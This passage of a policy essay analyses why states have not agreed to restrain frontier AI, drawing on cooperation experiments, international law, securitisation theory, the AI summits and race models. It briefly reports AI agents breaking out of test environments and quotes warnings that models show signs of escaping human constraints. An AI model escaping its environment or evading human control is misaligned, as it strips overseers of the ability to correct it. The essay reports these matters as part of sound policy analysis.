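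The incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments are harder to interpret. A sceptic can blame them on careless security, and the Singapore Consensus partly supports this. It says researchers had predicted some of the year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives had not been enough. This supports regulation, though of a fairly conventional kind. It also counts against the expectation that companies will be cautious enough to keep unreliable systems away from anything they could damage.

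Several safety researchers gave alarming estimates after the September resignation. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, another leading safety researcher, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These people know the systems well, but they also chose to work on this danger. Their estimates came with such different conditions that an average would mean little, so government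 officials still had no single answer from the experts.

### Why an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation

Even if every government accepted that a catastrophe lay ahead, they might still fail to prevent it, because nobody could tell them where the danger begins. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this problem in the laboratory with climate change in mind, but did not tell the players that.

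Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group's total fell below a threshold. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. They then all chose at the same time how many chips to buy.

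When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In a second version, they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. In a third, they knew the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and only one of ten groups reduced the probability of catastrophe, to 93%. When both were uncertain, three groups reduced it, to between 80% and 91%. A computerised wheel then picked the threshold, and every group in these last two versions suffered the loss.

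The players' payoffs explain the collapse. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is fifteen chips, which cost a player €6. A player who expects the others to buy their share could save that €6 by buying nothing, but would then lose €15 and a little of the common return. Each player therefore does better by contributing if the others do. Theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, where each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the rest.

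When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the common return, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group should keep buying until it reaches 200. But each player does better by not buying, whatever the others do, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Players proposed about 166 chips on average, pledged a total of about 158 and bought 77.

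Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. Full cooperation is stable only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than X/(c − b), where X is each player's loss in a catastrophe, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is the return on it to each player. With their numbers this is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. They compared five ranges, with ten groups for each:

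| Possible threshold, in chips | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Real governments negotiate repeatedly and learn as they go, so Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Halfway through, some groups got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. The researchers measured all groups against the average threshold of $120. Of the groups that knew the threshold from the start, 90% reached $120, compared with 30% of those that remained uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to within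 30% of the average made little difference, with 40% of groups reaching $120. When the warning narrowed the range to within 10%, 70% reached it. Contributions clearly rose in these groups, but there were too few groups to rule out chance as the explanation for the higher success rate. Only a fifth of the groups that got this more precise warning contributed enough to be completely safe.

Applied to AI, this suggests that more warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be may achieve little. Players cooperated just as well when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but they needed a fairly precise idea of where the danger started. No scientist can say which level of capability or which training run would bring a loss of control. The players also knew the odds of each possible threshold. Experimenters have found cooperation especially fragile when players do not know those odds,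 and governments do not know them for AI.

AI also differs from the game in ways that make cooperation harder. The students knew exactly what a chip cost, but no government knows what it would give up by slowing AI, and some expect they would forgo great wealth or new medicines. The students also knew there was a threshold, while LeCun would dispute that AI has one. Finally, the students' contributions were added together, so one player could make up for another who gave little. If a single reckless developer could cause the catastrophe, restraint by everyone else might not be enough to prevent it.

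The small number of leading AI powers could help, however. If two players, instead of ten, each had to contribute about fifteen chips, the threshold would be 30. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula would still allow a range of 15.8 chips, which would be about 26% either side of the threshold, compared with 5% for ten players. The United States and China might therefore cooperate under more uncertainty than 190 states could. This is only what the model implies, and the behavior of students playing for a few euros is weak evidence of how two rival governments would behave.

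The experiments do not rule out an agreement under uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of the threshold is not enough and that a treaty has to change the incentives in some other way. They suggest trade restrictions against countries that stay out, as in the treaty that protects the ozone layer, or technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them. Negotiators could also draw a red line well short of where they think the danger might begin. This would give governments something definite to coordinate on, but it would deter cheating only if governments imposed consequences for crossing the line.

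### Does the law already require precaution?

Some lawyers think that states must act even though the science is unsettled. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, accept that scientists disagree on the probability of extinction and that most of those who warn of it do not call it likely. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this has grown from a rule of environmental law into a general principle of international law. Human rights law also obliges states to protect life, not merely to refrain from taking it. They conclude that, together, these rules already require governments to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. After the warnings of September 2026, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should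 Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, likewise called for urgent international legal efforts.

The customary duty of care towards other countries, which lawyers call due diligence, strengthens the argument. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state fails in this duty if it ignores plausible signs of danger because the evidence is incomplete. The International Court of Justice applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion in July 2025. A government that let its companies train a dangerous model could hardly defend itself by saying that experts still disagreed.

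But Druzin and colleagues' argument needs firmer legal support than it has. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, and the United States has long resisted treating it as binding law. China signed the main treaty that protects the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1998 but has never ratified it. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state would find it very hard to bring either of them before the court.

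Even a clear duty would not settle what a state must do. Due diligence obliges a state to take care, but a government can answer that its existing tests and guidelines are careful enough. The precautionary principle can also support opposite policies, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued about the principle in general. It gives no rule for choosing which of two uncertain disasters to guard against first, so an American official who fears Chinese dominance more than a loss of control over AI could call building faster a precaution.

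The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did for the climate. The opinion would not be binding, but it could make inaction harder to defend and give smaller states a basis for their demands. In the climate case, the judges could rely on decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the governments before them accepted as the best available science. But experts disagree about whether frontier AI could lead to human extinction, so the judges would have to choose between them.

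## Why have warnings of extinction not led to emergency action?

Governments sometimes act before experts agree. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, so uncertainty about AI cannot be the whole reason why governments have taken no emergency measures against it. Another possible reason comes from securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes an emergency only when someone persuades the right people that it threatens their survival.

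### How an issue becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In the theory, a speaker, often a political leader but sometimes an official, a lobbyist or a campaign group, declares that something valuable may not survive. The thing in danger is called the "referent object" and is traditionally the state. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, then has to accept both the description of the threat and the exceptional measures the speaker wants, as Baele and Thomson explain in *Securitization Theory*. Such measures go beyond ordinary politics, for example by allowing secrecy or mass surveillance. If the audience refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitising move", according to Eroukhmanoff's *Securitisation Theory* (2018).

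Wæver took from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that some sentences perform an action rather than describe one, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise." Similarly, a president who calls migration a threat to national security claims the right to deal with it by unusual means. Eroukhmanoff adds that a persuasive speaker describes a point of no return and offers a way out. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande said that France was at war with an army of jihadists, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. The theory concerns how people came to treat such a threat as they did, and does not imply that the threat is imaginary.

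### Speaking for humanity

*Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) examined threats above the level of the state, which securitization theory had largely neglected. Scholars using the theory had concentrated on states and similar groups because these easily come to see each other as threats, while it is harder to find an audience for claims about a threat to the whole world. Humanity has no rival, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) suggests that a clearly defined rival strengthens a nation's sense of identity.

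Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, asked why states so often fail to act on threats to everyone. He studied early proposals for international control of atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. His dissertation abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, argues that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, because no world government can act for humanity. They may agree if their leaders see the danger mainly as one to humanity. If leaders think mainly of national security, rivalry prevails and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

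Sears thought three conditions decide which view wins: how stable the distribution of power is, what the people making security claims at home want and how much influence they have, and what leaders believe. According to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), he defended the dissertation in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The extinction statement and the AI summits came later, so they are a better test of his theory than the cases he built it from.

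It is circular to say that there is no AI treaty because securitisation failed, since Sears counts a case as a failure when states do too little about the danger. His claim about rivalry, however, can be tested. It would be weakened if the United States and China had agreed that AI threatened everyone, had not regarded each other as the greater danger, and had still done nothing.

Scientists and company heads were the first to warn that AI could cause extinction. The scientists have expert authority but no power to order emergency measures. The company heads build the systems they warn about, so an official can reasonably ask why they do not stop. Even so, the warning reached people in office. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence extinction statement in her annual address. Bareis and Ackerl, who criticize the catastrophe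 narrative, argue that it was already shaping policy decisions.

The speakers were much less clear about how to avert the threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who analysed 25 American official documents, expert statements and press articles, class the extinction statement as a claim of threat to all humanity that goes beyond conventional risk management. That classification seems too generous, because the statement proposes no measure. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence did propose an exceptional measure, but it came in October 2025, after many governments had turned to other aspects of AI.

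Many experts were not asking for emergency action. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish a threat, which looms and leads directly to harm, from a risk, a condition that makes future harm possible. Governments usually respond to risks with precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find that the joint statements from international meetings of AI scientists in 2023 and 2024 mostly followed this precautionary approach. The scientists spoke of catastrophe but asked for careful regulation.

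### What governments accepted at the AI summits

According to Time (2026), the AI summits were first designed for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade reported that twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed a declaration that recognised AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists the United States and China among the countries that endorsed it.

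The governments that signed the declaration accepted much of the claim about the danger, although the text did not mention extinction. They promised to cooperate and share information, which governments routinely do without an emergency, but they did not accept any exceptional measures.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more specific promises, though the most important came from companies. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks, define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. The hosts had also widened the agenda beyond safety to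 include innovation and inclusion.

France named the third meeting, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Around 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that restrictions would paralyse a very promising technology. Britain objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. The summit also brought investment pledges worth hundreds of billions (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

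In June 2025 G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that, Kraus found, does not contain the word "safety". It left out the dangers covered in the G7's 2023 code of conduct, such as biological threats. The main problems it raised were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people and countries would miss out on the technology. By then Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the new task of guarding against foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

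India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations had endorsed it. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that the count had risen to 89 countries, including every member of the G7, and the EU. The headline of Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) paired the declaration with a $200 billion investment boost.

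The text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted in New Delhi still mentioned secure and robust AI, but as a way of building trust and "maximizing societal and economic benefits". Its preamble describes humanity as the group that should share in AI's benefits, whereas the scientists who signed the 2023 statement had warned that AI might destroy humanity. Far more countries joined than at Bletchley, probably in part because joining required so little of them.

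No scientific finding between 2023 and 2026 showed frontier AI to be safe. Kraus attributes much of the change to the Trump administration, which distrusted foreign regulation and multilateral diplomacy. Some Republicans also took "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing policies on race, gender and misinformation, so they could mistake a warning about loss of control for an argument about those issues. But France was already resisting strict rules on general-purpose models in late 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office. Kraus also points to industry pressure, competition with China and growing evidence that AI was profitable.

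The retreat was partial. Kraus notes that several safety institutes continued to test models together and that Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI. This work fits the idea of managing a risk and did not require treating AI as an emergency.

### The rival emergency

Some governments have treated AI as a matter of national survival, but they feared a rival country. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the contest between the United States and China as a race for a strategic advantage that no rival could match. It calls this advantage both "a highly desirable prize and an existential risk should the race be lost". The risk in this case is to the nation rather than to humanity, and the remedy is to build AI faster.

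Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both kinds of language in American official documents. They marked passages by theme and compared a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI:

| | Commission report, 2019 | Executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marked passages on militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
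| Share of marked passages on regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mission shapes its language, since a body set up to consider national security will look for adversaries. The president's politics may matter too, but they found too few documents to separate its effect from that of the mission. Their method shows only what officials wrote, not whether it persuaded anyone.

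Policy is better evidence of that. In October 2022, a year before Bletchley, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AI that could surpass the best human minds at every task. Congress did not create one, but in July 2025, at an event called "Winning the AI Race", Trump signed an order to speed up environmental permits for data centres. In its plan for adopting new technology, published the same summer, NATO accepted some procedural risks in order to move faster.

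This rival claim meets the theory's conditions much better than the warning of extinction does. The speakers hold office, the state is a familiar thing to protect, and the audience already worries about China. A government can also take the proposed measures (funding, permits and export controls) without anyone else's consent. When American and Chinese officials signed the Bletchley Declaration, their governments had already spent a year in a dispute over chips that Washington justified as national defence. This supports Sears's account but does not prove that rivalry caused the lack of a treaty, since both governments might also have avoided binding limits for commercial reasons.

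*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, describes another obstacle, which could remain even if the rivalry eased. It builds on Sears's work to examine why states adopted nuclear weapons and then kept them. According to the summary in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians think there is a sizable chance that nuclear war will kill them, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. They regard it as distant and believe they can do nothing about it. The chance of disaster may look small in any one year, so each government has a reason to leave the problem to the next. The same could happen with AI if every new model brought large profits and only a slight additional risk, but this argument is much weaker if the danger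 is only a few years away.

### Did official language change back in 2026?

The strongest evidence against this account is that in the autumn of 2026, people close to power began to describe loss of control as a danger in its own right. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself at an accelerating pace) could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong.

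On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

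Both texts add something the 2023 warning lacked. Burnham is a head of government, and he spoke of a tipping point, which resembles the point of no return in Eroukhmanoff's account. The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, who are among those who would have to accept a limit on Chinese developers. What leaders believe about the threat, which is Sears's third condition, may therefore be changing.

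The measures have changed less. An essay in a party journal is not a decision by the leadership. China had also called American company heads' appeals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic" that autumn, which suggests that Chinese officials can take the danger seriously and still distrust a rival's remedy. Burnham's approach was ordinary diplomacy, proposing international principles that, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), were meant to come before a British AI law.

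### Would an emergency bring cooperation?

Wæver generally regarded securitisation as harmful, because leaders can use it to escape scrutiny and increase their own power. This risk would apply if more governments declared an emergency over AI, as people who want a treaty might hope. Hobson and Corry extend the worry to claims made for all humanity, since somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. A government outside the small group of AI powers might see a ban on new frontier models this way, because the ban would leave the existing leaders in place.

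Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the outcome depends on which threat a government has in mind and how it responds. A state that fears AI-designed pathogens might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. This would make other countries safer too. Even rivalry can have useful effects. If the United States forced its companies to protect their models against Chinese theft, terrorists would also find it harder to steal them. But a government that mainly wants to defeat a rival is likely to put AI to military use and take less care over safety. It might even attack an opponent's data centres if it feared that the opponent was about to gain a decisive lead.

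Governments can adopt some useful rules without treating AI as an emergency. Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and share test results, much as regulators require of drug and aircraft manufacturers. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so ordinary politics can also undo such rules quickly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect securitisation to be necessary only for much stronger measures, such as an agency with the power to register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. They prefer to treat AI as a risk to manage over the long term, and think this would make cooperation easier to sustain. This approach suits rules on testing and incident reports better than a ban on superintelligence, which few governments would accept as routine regulation.

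In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty fanciful. He argued that by the time rival governments took advanced AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake. If he is right, better warnings could speed up the race. But his argument assumes that the winner could control its system. A government that expected to lose control would have little reason to want the system first.

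## Is AI development a race that no state can leave alone?

A government that expected to lose control of an advanced AI system might build one anyway if it thought a rival was about to. It would face the danger either way, and if it held back it would also fall behind. This is the core of the argument from rivalry, which applies even to cautious leaders who believe the scientists, as long as they expect the other side to continue.

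### Why rivals arm when they would rather not

In a security dilemma, what one state does to be safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with life within a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbors. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British saw it as aimed at them. The Germans knew that Britain could hold their trade hostage in any quarrel, but the British often overlooked this.

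Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition largely holds for frontier AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own networks before attackers exploit them.

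According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Much of the argument about an AI treaty is likewise about how bad it would be to come second.

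A state may also reject an agreement that would leave both sides better off if it expects the other to gain more, because the other could later use its larger gain to threaten it. A limit on training new models, for example, could freeze the leader's advantage or give the follower time to catch up. This problem of relative gains is most severe when two powers dominate, since a state with many rivals may offset its losses to one with gains over others.

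Even if both governments thought the terms were fair, each would have to trust the other to keep honouring them. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that would like to promise never to exploit its future strength. The declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack before then. Powell (2006) argues that several such commitment problems, which the political scientist James Fearon had described separately, share one mechanism, a shift in power so large and fast that the state that gains strength will no longer accept any bargain made beforehand.

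One commitment problem arises when states bargain over something that will affect their future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A treaty on frontier AI could create this problem, because its limits would help decide which states were stronger afterwards. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* extends the reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk that a state would attack before its rival built it. A pause would also leave each country with its chips and engineers, and Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors. But the commitment problem is only as serious as the shift in power that AI would bring, and scholars disagree about how large that shift would be.

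### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

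A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

In a model of a race between n equal teams, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team chooses a safety level s, while e measures how much the teams dislike each other and μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Because each team starts with a 1/n chance of winning, the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε/n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike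 each other more, and more precautions when skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
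| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely in every case here. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When all the teams can see each other's capability, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes large risks if the second team is close behind. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether the race is close.

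Neither result always holds. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and they are less likely to win against many rivals. A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, shows that information about rivals can lower the danger if teams learn they are far apart and so compete less, but can raise it if they learn they are level, since they may then start cutting corners.

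The model shows why competitors might take too few precautions, but it is less useful for explaining why they do not agree to take more. Its teams choose only once and cannot make a deal, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could help. A simpler model, in which two states each choose between racing and restraint, can show when a deal would hold.

### A worked example

The payoffs in this example are invented. If both states restrain themselves, each gets 6. If one races alone and there is no catastrophe, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of coming first, so its expected payoff is 5. If there is a catastrophe, each state gets −30, whoever caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is p when one state races and q when both do.

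A lone racer therefore expects a payoff of 10 × (1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p, and its rival expects −30p. When both race, each expects 5 × (1 − q) − 30q = 5 − 35q.

| What a state expects if | Formula | p = 5%, q = 10% | p = 15%, q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| both restrain themselves | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| it races alone | 10 − 40p | 8 | 4 |
| it restrains itself alone | −30p | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| both race | 5 − 35q | 1.5 | −2 |

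With the lower risks, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back too. If its rival races, the state gets 1.5 by racing and −1.5 by holding back. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and each ends up with 1.5 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back. Promises to hold back wouldn't help, because each state would do better by breaking its own.

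The higher risks turn the game into a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may run off after a rabbit. A state that expects its rival to show restraint now does best by doing the same, since restraint yields 6 and racing yields 4. If it expects its rival to race, it still loses less by racing too, since racing yields −2 and restraint yields −4.5. Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

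If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing as long as 10 − 40p is greater than 6, which is true when it believes the risk, p, is below 10%. Above 10%, it does better by holding back too. A change in the states' beliefs about the risk can therefore change the game, even if their weapons, wealth and institutions stay the same. Experts' estimates of the risk fall on both sides of any such threshold.

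Restraint in the stag hunt also takes some trust. With the higher risks, a state does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is at least 56% likely to do the same. The two states also need similar beliefs about the danger. If one government believes the lower figures and the other believes the higher ones, the first will race whatever its rival does. The second, if it knows this, will race too, even though it would have preferred joint restraint to any other outcome.

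Concern for relative gains raises the threshold for p further. Suppose each state subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own payoff when there is no catastrophe. Joint restraint is then worth only 3 to each state, while racing alone at the higher risk is still worth 4 because the rival gains nothing. This turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, and p would have to exceed 17.5% before a state did best by matching its rival's restraint.

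If a second racer adds a lot of danger, the states may be in what Jervis and others call a game of Chicken. With p at 5%, this happens once q is above about 19%. Each state would still prefer to race alone, but it would back down if it were sure the other would not. Both then have a reason to seem committed to racing, so a government's insistence that it will race no matter what may be a bargaining tactic.

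### Would a large enough catastrophe stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors may race however large the loss they would share in a catastrophe. This could happen, for example, if a second racer adds no danger. A state whose rival is already racing then faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it races too. The size of the loss therefore doesn't affect its decision, and it races for the chance of coming first.

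*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one, and the model assumes that a single country speeding up creates the whole risk of catastrophe for both. A country's gain from speeding up alone is the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If this gain exceeds the harm from the catastrophe, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it does not, it is stable for both to keep the normal pace, but it is also stable for both to race, however great the harm.

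Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. In many repeated games, players cooperate because they expect to be punished later for cheating. Here the game ends when AGI arrives, so the threat of punishment is weaker if a country expects AGI soon. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely in any one round and a steady pace brings good returns in the meantime.

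Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, a state that pauses to make its system safe can still win, so its restraint reduces the danger even when its rival is racing. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. For two evenly matched states that have a fairly good idea of what superintelligence would require and see no value in second place, their formulas imply that joint restraint becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state should pause even if its rival does not.

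Between those figures, the states are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. If the loser could keep 30% of the value of winning, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.8. In some unequal contests, the leader pauses but the state behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake.

Most people would presumably consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning a race is good, so on this model a government that accepted the 15% figure ought to stop without waiting for anyone. No leading government has stopped, which suggests either that officials don't believe the figure or that the model omits something important. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, but their examples of government action are mostly from 2023 and 2024, before the AI summits turned towards investment. One co-author is Anthony Aguirre,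 whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for the ban that the paper defends.

### Watching the rival

A model in which each side chooses once between racing and pausing leaves out the chance to see what a rival does and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time, and they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and both firms face a risk of disaster once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. That risk can grow as the gap widens.

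When this risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can be stable, and when it is high, racing indefinitely is not. The leader has a reason to slow down unilaterally because its capability determines the level of danger, whereas a follower adds none until it catches up. Faster progress in safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

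Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that knowledge about rivals is dangerous, but the teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see a rival speeding up and respond. A treaty would therefore gain more from showing each side what the other is doing now than from publicly ranking who is ahead.

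A pause also depends on trust. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop.

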